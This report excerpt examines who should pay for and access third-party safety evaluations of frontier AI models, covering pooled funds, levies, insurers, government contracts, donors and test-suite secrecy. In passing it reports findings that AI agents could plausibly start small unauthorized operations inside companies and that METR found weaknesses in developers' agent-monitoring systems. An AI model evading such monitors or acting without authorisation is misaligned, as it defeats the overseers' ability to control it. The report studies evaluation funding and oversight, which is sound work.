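A fund could set evaluators' fees in advance almost as easily as Gujarat did. Random assignment is harder, because few organizations can test for biological risks. If only two qualify, a developer can try to win the favor of both. With random assignment, as with rotation, evaluators must also either share a suite, which makes a leak more likely, or each use their own, which makes a developer's scores from different years harder to compare.

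Rechecks should work well because two teams can test exactly the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $100,000 per test, expects eight more assignments from the fund, and will lose them all if a recheck exposes careless work. If there is a 20% chance of a recheck, and a recheck always exposes the problem, carelessness costs the evaluator an expected 0.2 × $800,000 = $160,000. Skimping is then worthwhile only if it saves more than that.

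The accuracy bonus would need a different design because a capability test shows only the least a model can do, whereas Gujarat's engineers were measuring something with a true value. Two teams that made little effort could report the same low score and both earn the bonus, even if the model was far more capable. A fund could instead reward the second team for getting a higher score from the model than the first team did, and cut the first team's pay when the gap is large.

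The effect on AI evaluators could also be much smaller than 80%. Gujarat's audits were often so cheap that the auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported, and there is no comparable evidence of invented results in AI testing. AI companies would respond as the plants did only if somebody acts on a bad score, since accurate reports would have changed little in Gujarat if the regulator had never punished anyone.

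### Membership fees, levies and legal duties

A pool still needs contributors, and a developer that expects others to pay gains by staying out. The main ways of raising the money differ in how easily a company can refuse:

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who picks the evaluator? | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary membership, as in MLCommons | Members, through dues | The membership body | Yes |
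| Compulsory levy | Every company the law covers | The fund or a regulator | No |
| Illinois audit law | The audited developer | The audited developer | No, if it is large enough |
| EU code of practice | The developer, in practice | The developer | Yes, by not signing |

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and universities, best known for tests of how fast computers run AI. In 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in 12 categories. Half of its 24,000 prompts are for practice and half are hidden. AILuminate shows that competitors can jointly support a test that keeps many of its prompts hidden. But it measures whether a model gives unsafe answers, not the most help the model could give a determined attacker, and writing its prompts takes less specialized labor than building long tasks in virology or hacking. Members also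 help design the test, which gives them a reason to join but lets them influence how their own products are tested.

Under a compulsory levy, companies can't choose whether to pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy could greatly expand outside auditing, and that an industry body, an independent organization or a regulator could manage the money. It doesn't recommend a particular way of paying, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial. In the United States, a 2002 accounting law requires listed companies to fund a board that inspects their auditors, mostly in proportion to their market value. This is only a partial precedent, because the levy pays for the inspectors and each company still hires its own auditor. A national levy would also be hard to collect from a foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the country.

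Illinois instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The similar laws in California and New York require no such audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer pays for the audit. Under the bill, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* described it before it became law, the fee cannot depend on the result and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the company. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

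The audits may not fund many private suites either. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with its section on developers' safety frameworks. An auditor could meet that requirement without running any tests, by confirming that the developer ran the ones it had promised. Crowell & Moring describes the audits more broadly, as examinations of models' risks and protections. The amount of testing the law leads to will depend on which reading auditors and state officials adopt.

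The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring tests. Developers that sign it agree to independent outside evaluations, including some after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. The code sets up no common fund, so in practice each developer finds and pays its own evaluators. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Because developers are exempt if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, the duty is weakest where few suites exist, although steady clients may encourage evaluators to build more.

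A law could require developers to be tested and to pay for the testing through a fund, so that they couldn't refuse to pay or choose their own evaluator. Gujarat's current system, in which software picks each plant's auditor, comes close to this.

### Antitrust and capture

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that pool money have to be careful about what else they agree on. Paying for a shared test is unlikely to be illegal in itself. The legal risk is greater if contributors also agree to delay models that score above some level, tell each other their release dates, or keep a rival out of a test that customers expect. A fund that buys most of the evaluations in an industry could also hold fees down, which may leave evaluators without enough money to evaluate models well. Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent nonprofit manager would reduce antitrust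 concerns. The manager could, for example, learn every company's release schedule without passing it on. A law that required contributions and set the terms would offer stronger protection.

Both dangers were present in an American case from the 1980s. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve competing plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to their actions, even though they had followed the association's voting rules.

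Companies could most easily capture an AI fund if votes were proportional to contributions. On the 2026 forecasts, Amazon would provide about 30% of the total, and Amazon and Google together would provide over 57%, enough to outvote everyone else. The fund's founders could give large contributors no extra votes and reserve a majority of seats for people with no tie to the industry. Large contributors could still threaten to withdraw, and losing Amazon would cost the fund $110 million a year. Fixing contributions for several years would weaken that threat, and a compulsory levy would nearly remove it, although companies could still lobby lawmakers to lower the rate.

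### Business buyers

Businesses that use AI could fund tests by subscribing to an evaluator's private results. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions customers in regulated or high-stakes sectors as possible funders. Subscribers want accurate reports, so the evaluator has no reason to favor a developer. If the model is already being sold, the evaluator does not need the developer's money or an early copy.

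Subscriptions work only while the results stay private, which may be why credit rating agencies gave them up. Suppose 200 businesses each pay $10,000 a year. The resulting $2 million covers the illustrative suite's cost of $1,475,000 in each later year. If a third of the businesses cancel because they can get the headline scores for free, revenue falls to about $1.33 million and the evaluator loses money. The evaluator could publish results some months after subscribers see them, but this would delay the warning to the public.

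Buyers also care more about dangers to themselves than about dangers everyone shares. A hospital will pay to learn whether an attacker can trick its AI system into revealing patients' records. It gains no more than anyone else from learning that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen, so it has reason to let others pay for that test. Cyberattacks are a partial exception. A bank is an obvious target, and a detailed account of what the newest open-weight model can break into would help it decide which defenses to strengthen first. The evaluator would have to vet such subscribers carefully, because criminals could use the same account.

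### Insurers

Insurers have paid for public safety tests for decades. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. The institute generally buys its cars from dealers, so it needs neither money nor permission from the manufacturers. Drivers can read the ratings for free, but safer cars reduce insurers' claims enough to justify the cost.

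The institute has also found that manufacturers can design for a published test. In 2012 it introduced a crash test that struck the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened the side they knew it would hit. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

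*Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers natural buyers of AI audits because they profit from judging risk accurately. This is persuasive for ordinary losses, such as files deleted by a customer's faulty AI agent, but less so for catastrophes, where the insurer bears only a small part of the loss. Suppose a $3 million suite would halve the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. Society would save an expected $250 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million would save only $2.5 million, less than the suite's price, so it would not buy the suite. If insurers together covered $5 billion of the loss, they would save $25 million and could justify buying it jointly, but they would still ignore nine-tenths of the benefit when deciding how much testing to pay for.

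Insurers set such limits partly because AI losses can be correlated, meaning that many occur at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, can expect about 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, as car crashes nearly are, it will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all 10,000 customers use the same AI model and a single flaw would affect them all, the average is still 100 claims a year, but there are none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. To pay the claims in that year, the insurer would have to hold about 80 times as much money as it would for independent claims, so it is likely to cap the cover or exclude the risk. It then has no financial reason to prevent the losses it doesn't cover.

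Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) adds that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one, and that the company's current cover may be insufficient. Companies describe risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic also mentions "existential risks to humanity" in the filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and no insurance policy could pay out after a loss of that kind.

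Rare disasters also leave insurers without evidence. A car insurer can check whether highly rated cars lead to fewer claims, but nobody can yet compare virology scores with claims for AI-assisted pandemics. An insurer also pays only if its client is legally responsible, so Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws before relying on discounts for companies that accept outside testing. Their model is a German association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. But boilers explode one at a time, and each explosion does far less damage than a pandemic would.

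Nuclear power is a closer comparison. In the United States, each reactor's operator buys private insurance up to a limit. If an accident costs more, federal law makes the operators of all the other reactors contribute, up to a second limit. Every operator therefore has money at stake in the safety of its competitors' plants. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants and keeps its ratings confidential. A similar law for AI would give developers a reason to pay for tests of one another's models, at least up to the amount each would owe after a disaster.

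## What can governments and donors pay for?

Governments and donors can pay for tests of catastrophic risks, which buyers and insurers have too little reason to fund. Governments can also build tests from classified information and sign multi-year contracts, although politics can disrupt both. Donors can support work that no government or company has ordered. But evaluators with either kind of funding usually still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

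### The argument for public money

Taxation deals directly with free-riding. The two neighbors who would not build a radio station would each be 25 better off if a government taxed them 75 apiece and built it. A test that leads a developer to fix a dangerous model protects almost everyone, so it is reasonable to tax almost everyone for it. A government could also make up the shortfall in private spending, if it knew what a suite was worth to everyone.

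Some tests also need knowledge that only states have. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 post by Britain's AI Security Institute, says that state-backed evaluators can build national security information into their tests. A realistic test follows a specific path to harm, and details about such paths and the people who might take them are often highly sensitive.

This argument covers fewer tests than it might seem to. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a workshop memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that much of the work on biological evaluations requires no security clearance. For example, an evaluator can test how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods without using classified information.

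### The arguments against it

A suite needs money every year, but government funding can change from one year to the next. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of NIST, the parent agency of the US testing center, by 43%, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). Congress refused and gave the agency $1.85 billion, according to *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. If the cut had gone through, replacing old tasks would have been easy to postpone. In the illustrative budget, skipping a year's replacements saves $825,000, but the evaluator then works with a half-worn suite and still has to replace the tasks later.

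Politicians can also direct a government evaluator's work. *AP sources*, an Associated Press story published by PBS News in November 2026, reported that officials at the US center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department. The center has no permanent leader, according to ABC News. Earlier sections call it CAISI, but NIST's page now uses its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page lists the center's duties, which include testing American models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An office with both duties has an incentive to favor good results for American models.

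Political pressure seems to affect the center's results more than its methods. The center has paused its public reports on model reviews, but NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring uplift.

Hiring is also difficult, and more public money would not quickly produce more virologists who understand AI. NIST advertised a job designing and running biology evaluations under direct-hire authority, a special procedure for occupations in which the agency has a "severe shortage of candidates".

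Finally, public funding makes taxpayers cover a cost that, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, AI companies should arguably cover. A levy would avoid this, but a government without one must either pay for the test or forgo it.

### Three ways for a state to pay

Thurnherr and colleagues compare three ways for a state to obtain evaluations, besides having AI companies develop their own:

| Approach | Advantages | Disadvantages |
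|---|---|---|
| A government institute builds the suite | Tight security, independence from developers, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to create other evaluators |
| The institute hires experts to build it jointly | Specialist knowledge, close oversight, possible access to classified information | Expensive, and takes effort to coordinate |
| The state gives grants to outside evaluators | More evaluators, freedom to experiment, repeated tests by different teams | Less oversight and less public accountability |

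To choose among them, they first ask who can build a given test, which depends on the skills, money, clearances and model access it requires. They then ask which of these organizations could build it fastest and which are independent enough, given how much harm the test is meant to prevent. A company with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if the government could easily find out that its test didn't work.

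In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues argue that a government institute should build tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because these tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. A study of how much a model helps people with unclassified biology depends more on expertise than on classified information, so they think governments should fund several outside teams and perhaps also require developers to build some tests. They reach the same conclusion about testing for cyber misuse through a model's ordinary interface, because there are plenty of experts outside government.

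They may be too optimistic about the cost of the biology study. They expect it to be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical development. The British institute found that studies with human participants take a lot of time and careful design, and it could not run them for every danger. Grants for such studies would therefore have to pay for recruiting and supervising participants as well as writing the questions.

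Depending on one public institute is also risky, since it could lose its budget. Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to share the costs of new evaluators for two to four years, through quick grants or by accepting some of their legal liability, and then to focus on supervising a market. That plan works only if the evaluators find customers. For tests of catastrophic risks, the people who benefit most will still be people who never buy anything from an evaluator, so some of the subsidy may have to be permanent.

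### Britain builds most of its own tests

The British institute has followed the first approach. By 2024 it had built what it described as one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. Its post describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If these reveal something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The most serious cases call for full expert red-teaming and possibly human studies, which can take several more weeks.

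This arrangement saves money because the institute uses its scarcest staff only when the result of a cheap automated test warrants it. But if the automated test misses a danger, the institute won't run the expensive one, and it acknowledges that it doesn't know how reliably the automated tests predict the results of the expensive ones.

Its published contracts are mostly for things other than test tasks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* covers an outside review of the institute's methods for about £64,000. The department's *International Resource* (2025) records that the government agreed to pay £720,000 for help in recruiting experts and delivering the International AI Safety Report.

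### What American contracts have bought

The US center has relied more on outside experts. In August 2025 it signed agreements with five organizations to develop chemical and biological evaluations, according to GovContractFinder's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). They included Battelle, a research nonprofit, and the consulting firm Deloitte. The agreements ran for a year, with four optional one-year extensions and a total ceiling of $3 million. The center places individual orders under that ceiling, according to Signature Science (2025), another of the five.

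The government may spend less than the $3 million ceiling. Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* lists $331,800 committed to SecureBio, or 11% of the ceiling. At $150 an hour, the committed amount would buy about 2,200 hours of expert work, a little over one person-year. Even the full $3 million would support the illustrative suite for about a year and a half.

Once the terms are in place, buying this way lets the center order a new set of questions without starting another competition. Setting the terms took over four months. The government invited bids in April 2025 and warned that it could not award anything until it had approvals under the administration's cost-cutting program, according to G2Xchange's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*.

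The center obtained a different suite through a research partnership with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 withheld questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts assembled the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

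The government chose chemistry as the subject, which avoided one of the dangers of letting a company design a test. But American law allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and equipment, but not money, to this type of partnership, so Scale had to pay its own share of the cost. Scale told FedScoop that it could build such tests repeatedly in any field the government cares about, and it may regard DualChem partly as an advertisement. Scale also sells training data to developers, so a suite that looks free to taxpayers comes with the conflict of interest that Bansal and Maini described.

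The United States has turned to its intelligence agencies for the most sensitive cyber tests. A 2026 executive order, EO 14409, sets up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and developers that take part give the government access to any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

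The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on government money rather than developers' money. They could catch an honest error by the agency, but this dependence would make them less reliable judges if an official wanted a particular answer.

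### What the European Union has bought

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, has the legal power to evaluate those models but needs outside expertise. Its tender for technical help was worth €9.08 million and had six parts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives the amounts for three of them: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control over AI systems.

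A group led by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, won the first of these. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two other members, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. It says that over three years the group will work out how AI could contribute to an attack, propose thresholds, develop tests and evaluate leading models. SecureBio will adapt tests it already owns, write new ones to fill gaps, check their quality and compare models' scores with those of human experts.

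The budget is small for so much work. Spread evenly, €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year across six organizations, about half the illustrative suite's cost in each later year. The contract is affordable mainly because SecureBio has already built some of the tests.

AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a copy of the tender, describes the new tools as "private to the Commission". Keeping them private protects them from leaks, but American and British officials who want similar tests will have to pay for their own. A contract could instead let the Commission share the tasks with a few allied institutes that meet its security rules.

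The process was also slow. The Commission opened the tender by early May 2025 (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025), and bids were due on August 25 (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). FAR.AI announced that it had been selected in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened. Z.ai, by comparison, released GLM-5.2 and its successor within two months of each other.

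### What donations have bought

METR shows that an evaluator can raise large sums from donations. In 2024 it was due to receive about $17 million of a $38 million package shared with the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* later reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. That would cover the first year of about 30 suites like the illustrative one, though METR will also spend it on risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and other work, possibly over several years. Tech Policy Press's description of donations as too small no longer fits METR, though it may still fit the rest of the field.

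The donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British institute, so some of this money is public. METR also has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss of control. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that employees of leading developers are not allowed to donate.

This money has paid for work that would have been hard to sell. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. Each company might have commissioned a report on itself, but none had much reason to buy one comparing evidence from all four. METR also released its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

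Governments have benefited from other donors' spending too. Open Philanthropy notes that governments have used benchmarks from its 2023 funding call. For example, the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release with tasks that included LAB-Bench, which tests biology skills, and Cybench, which tests cyber skills. By early 2025, however, Open Philanthropy listed the call as "on hiatus". Donors can change direction as suddenly as politicians, without having to explain the change to voters.

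Relying on one donor can resemble relying on one client. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The donor has no model to sell and so no obvious interest in a particular score, but an evaluator that wants another gift has reason to study what its largest donor finds important. METR's longer list of supporters gives it some protection from this pressure.

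### Does free access compromise METR?

METR gets what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models, so free tokens are a subsidy. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator may have to rely on a developer for access to a model that isn't yet on sale, but it has less excuse for taking free tokens for work it could do with models it pays for.

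METR could afford at least some of what it now gets free. Running ten released models on the illustrative suite costs $400,000 a year, less than 1% of $71 million. METR's actual use is probably much heavier, since the intruder's $600,000 of spending did not stand out at first. But money can't buy early access to an unreleased model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to cooperate among the factors that determine how much auditing METR can do.

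METR's reliance on AI companies for access does not seem to have stopped it from publishing criticism. In March 2026 it reported several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The criticism did not end the relationship, since METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November. In October it also published weaknesses it had found in OpenAI's monitoring. But both companies had let METR look for weaknesses and may have wanted to know about them. Outsiders can't see whether METR ever softened a finding or avoided a question to protect its access.

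Like METR, the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI accepts credits but not cash from six companies, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such evaluators could reduce the problem by paying for access to released models and publishing the value of the credits they accept from each company. For unreleased models, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body negotiate access on evaluators' behalf. Government institutes could use similar help, since the US center also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

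### Leicht's criticism

Donors may bring a bias of their own. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a post written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht argues that evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic findings. The press and social media reward a frightening new capability. They give less attention to how often a model would misbehave, and a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as 50%. Developers can benefit too, because an alarming result advertises a powerful model.

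Leicht also complains that the same donors support both evaluators and policy groups that want laws to require evaluations. In effect, the policy groups are campaigning for the evaluators' future income. Opponents of regulation can easily point this out, even when the tests are sound. Leicht would make evaluators ordinary businesses with no political mission and let governments or civil society groups, which have no stake in the evaluation industry, decide what to order from them.

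There is good evidence that METR publishes undramatic results. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. An evaluator determined to make AI look powerful would not have publicized this result. METR's 2026 assessment of the four companies was also balanced. It found that AI agents could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation inside a company, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

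Exaggerating a dangerous capability is also harder than understating one. Careless testing can lower a score, but it can't get a model to complete a task that is beyond it, unless the grading is faulty or the answers have leaked. The pressure Leicht describes is therefore more likely to affect which tests an evaluator builds and which results it promotes. Outsiders can partly check for this by comparing the evaluator's press releases with its full reports, even if the tasks are secret.

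The complaint about advocacy is harder to answer. METR helped develop the idea that companies should tie their safeguards to capability tests, and it employs policy staff. Thurnherr and colleagues' memo, which recommends public support for evaluators, has a co-author from SecureBio, which later won the European contract. The memo lists its authors' employers, and people who know how to build tests are naturally the ones who write about funding them. But a government should not rely only on their advice when deciding how much to spend.

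Leicht's remedy could lead to lenient auditing, because a business without a mission depends on repeat customers, and the customer may be the company under test. The remedy would work better if governments or a pooled fund bought the tests. Until they buy enough to support an industry, removing donors would leave evaluators more dependent on developers.

### Which costs suit each source?

| Cost | Governments | Donors |
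|---|---|---|
| Creating tasks | Tests that need classified information, and contracts for known gaps | New methods and neglected dangers |
| Renewing tasks | Contracts lasting several years | Only while a grant lasts |
| Running tests | Models that matter to national security, including foreign ones | Released models, and comparisons across companies |
| Security | Protected buildings and cleared staff | Evaluators' general running costs |

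Creating tasks suits donors well because it has a clear end. Open Philanthropy expected its grants to last between six months and two years, and its usual range went up to $5 million. The illustrative suite fits within both limits, at about $3.8 million over two years. A third year would exceed both, bringing the total to about $5.3 million, just as the models were becoming able to solve the tasks.

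Renewing a test suite therefore requires a funder that expects to keep paying. Governments can sign contracts for three to five years, although the American agreements let officials decline each extension. A contract that guaranteed a minimum number of new tasks every year would be more useful to an evaluator than one with a high ceiling but no guaranteed orders. SecureBio also earns steady income by licensing its tests to several developers, which it calls "a more durable model" than one-off projects.

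The cost of running tests rises with the number of models, while grants and public budgets are usually fixed in advance. At $40,000 per model, testing 25 models a year instead of ten would raise the illustrative suite's running costs from $400,000 to $1 million. A fixed budget is therefore safer when the evaluator can choose which models to test, as the US center does with Chinese open-weight models, than when it has to test every new release.

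Security is the easiest cost for donors to overlook because it produces nothing to publish. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and has to maintain that system whether or not it is running tests. A grant restricted to task writing would not pay for this, so donors who want private suites have to give unrestricted money as well. Donations are of little use for classified tasks because a charity can't grant security clearances.

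## Who should see or run the tasks?

Most people who rely on a private suite need only its published scores and design. A developer can have its model tested without receiving a copy of the test. Only organizations that must run the tests themselves, mainly a few government institutes, need both the questions and the answers. Encrypted hardware can now let a closed model answer questions that its developer never sees, but its use on leading developers' models is still at the pilot stage.

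### A ladder of access

An evaluator can offer different levels of access to a suite, much as Charnock and Casper sort evaluators' access to models into levels. Each row of the table gives the user more access than the row above it.

| Access | What the user learns | What can leak | Who plausibly belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published design and results | What the test measures and how models score | Its subjects and methods | Everyone |
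| Sample tasks | The format and rough difficulty | The format, which developers can practice | Academics and all developers, or only vetted readers if the subject is hazardous |
| A run hosted by the evaluator | How one model performs | The score, and sometimes the questions | Any developer, and foreign institutes that want a model tested |
| Task statements without answers | Exactly what the test asks | The questions, which specialists could answer | Academics and officials who check the test's quality |
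| The full suite | Everything needed to run and grade the test | Everything | Government institutes and a few trusted foreign partners |

Testing a closed model on its developer's servers can disclose the questions, because the developer receives them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in this way. The total came to about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Open-weight developers are the safest to admit, because the evaluator can run their models on its own machines.

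A reader who has to judge whether the questions are clear and cover the subject can work from the task statements without the answers. A developer under test shouldn't see even the statements, because it could pay specialists to answer them, as OpenAI could have done with FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems.

Governments have the best claim to the full suite, because they may need to run it on classified computers or repeat a test whose result a developer disputes. An academic who wants to study the answers can do so at the evaluator's office, or wait until the evaluator retires the harmless tasks. Whether a foreign institute should have access depends on how well it keeps secrets and how far the two governments trust each other.

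Institutes without that trust can still cooperate on methods. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group of organizations in China, the European Union, Britain and elsewhere that test models' biological capabilities. The group aims, among other things, to agree on how to interpret findings, which its members can do without exchanging tasks.

### The ARC Prize's three sets

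ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out the rule behind a few examples of colored grids. Its second version, ARC-AGI-2, has public, semi-private and private tasks. Anyone can download the public ones, 1,000 for training and 120 for evaluation, from ARC Prize. The semi-private set has 120 tasks for testing commercial models. The private set has another 120 for the competition's final scores, and only a few trusted parties can see it.

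ARC Prize tested over 400 people to match the difficulty of the three evaluation sets. It expects a system's scores on the three sets to differ by less than one percentage point if the system has not overfitted to the public tasks.

ARC Prize's private set can serve many users although hardly anyone can see it. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted programs to be run on the tasks instead of receiving the tasks themselves. The developer of a closed model won't hand it over, so ARC Prize has to send tasks to the developer. The largest companies therefore take a less secure test than independent contestants do.

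ARC Prize limits the exposure with several rules. Besides requiring developers to keep no data, it tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, and it spends at most $10,000 on a run. It switches off web search, which could carry tasks onto the web. It also tells developers not to use the test as a development tool, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

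The ban on keeping data can prevent some models from being tested. In 2026 Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, but said it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions. The refusal protected the tasks but left the public without a verified score for one of the strongest models then available.

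Even the public samples have weakened the hidden sets. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's color codes in its reasoning, such as green for the number 3, although the prompt contained only numbers. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC data. Because the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, such training can raise a model's score on both. ARC Prize could not tell whether the training was deliberate or how much it helped.

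ARC-AGI-3 replaced the earlier grid puzzles with interactive games. ARC Prize took the scores in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* from semi-private games and released replays of the models playing public ones. Readers can see how a model fails without learning anything about the games used for scoring.

### A restricted biology test

ARC's tasks are harmless puzzles, so a leak only spoils the scores. A leak of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, could also enable misuse. As a first safeguard, SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The omission keeps questions on those methods from leaking, but it also means the test can't show whether a model could help with them.

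Anyone can read the results on SecureBio's dashboard, which has scores from the VCT and other biology tests and covers models from nine companies over more than three years. The makers of open-weight models can get scores too. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, gives Beam's score on the VCT's text-only questions.

Access to the questions is narrower. SecureBio withholds the answers from developers, and it can change or refuse an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. The European Commission may also get the answers, because SecureBio has agreed to build the VCT into the Commission's system for assessing models.

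For everyone else, the terms depend on the request. In an FAQ about a similar test of laboratory skills, SecureBio says that it will not make the test open access, and that it may publish all, part or none of the test, or give access on conditions.

A request form for related material shows what such conditions can look like. The WMDP benchmark tests models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and it has an accompanying collection of biology papers for testing ways to make models forget such knowledge. Applicants for the papers fill in CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit). They give their affiliations, name every collaborator who may see the papers, and agree not to share them with anyone else without permission.

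The form tells applicants to send an email if the papers haven't arrived within 24 hours, so the vetting is probably light. Vetting can't stop an applicant from lying or making copies, but if the material turns up elsewhere, the owners know whom to ask. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu similarly wants legitimate researchers to have pathogen data, but not through anonymous posting "where no one can track who downloads it."

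Some of the VCT may eventually be safe to release. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test in 2025, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes many biology tests as almost saturated. SecureBio says the VCT covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work, so it could retire the test, sort the questions and publish the safer ones. Its test on dangerous human pathogens would be much harder to release.

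### Technical ways to share less

Technical tools can let an evaluator use a test with a developer's model while trusting the developer less:

| Method | What it hides from the developer | What the evaluator has to trust | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract not to keep data | Nothing | The developer | Routine for ARC Prize |
| Publishing the questions with scrambled answers (hashmarks) | Answers | That users report honestly and can't guess the answers | Proposed in 2023 |
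| Giving the test and the model to a third party | Questions and answers | The third party | Kaggle competitions |
| Running both inside an encrypted processor (a secure enclave) | Questions and answers | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the software | Pilots in 2024 and 2026 |
| Calculating on scrambled data (multi-party computation) | Questions and answers | The mathematics, and usually that both sides follow the rules | Research on small models |

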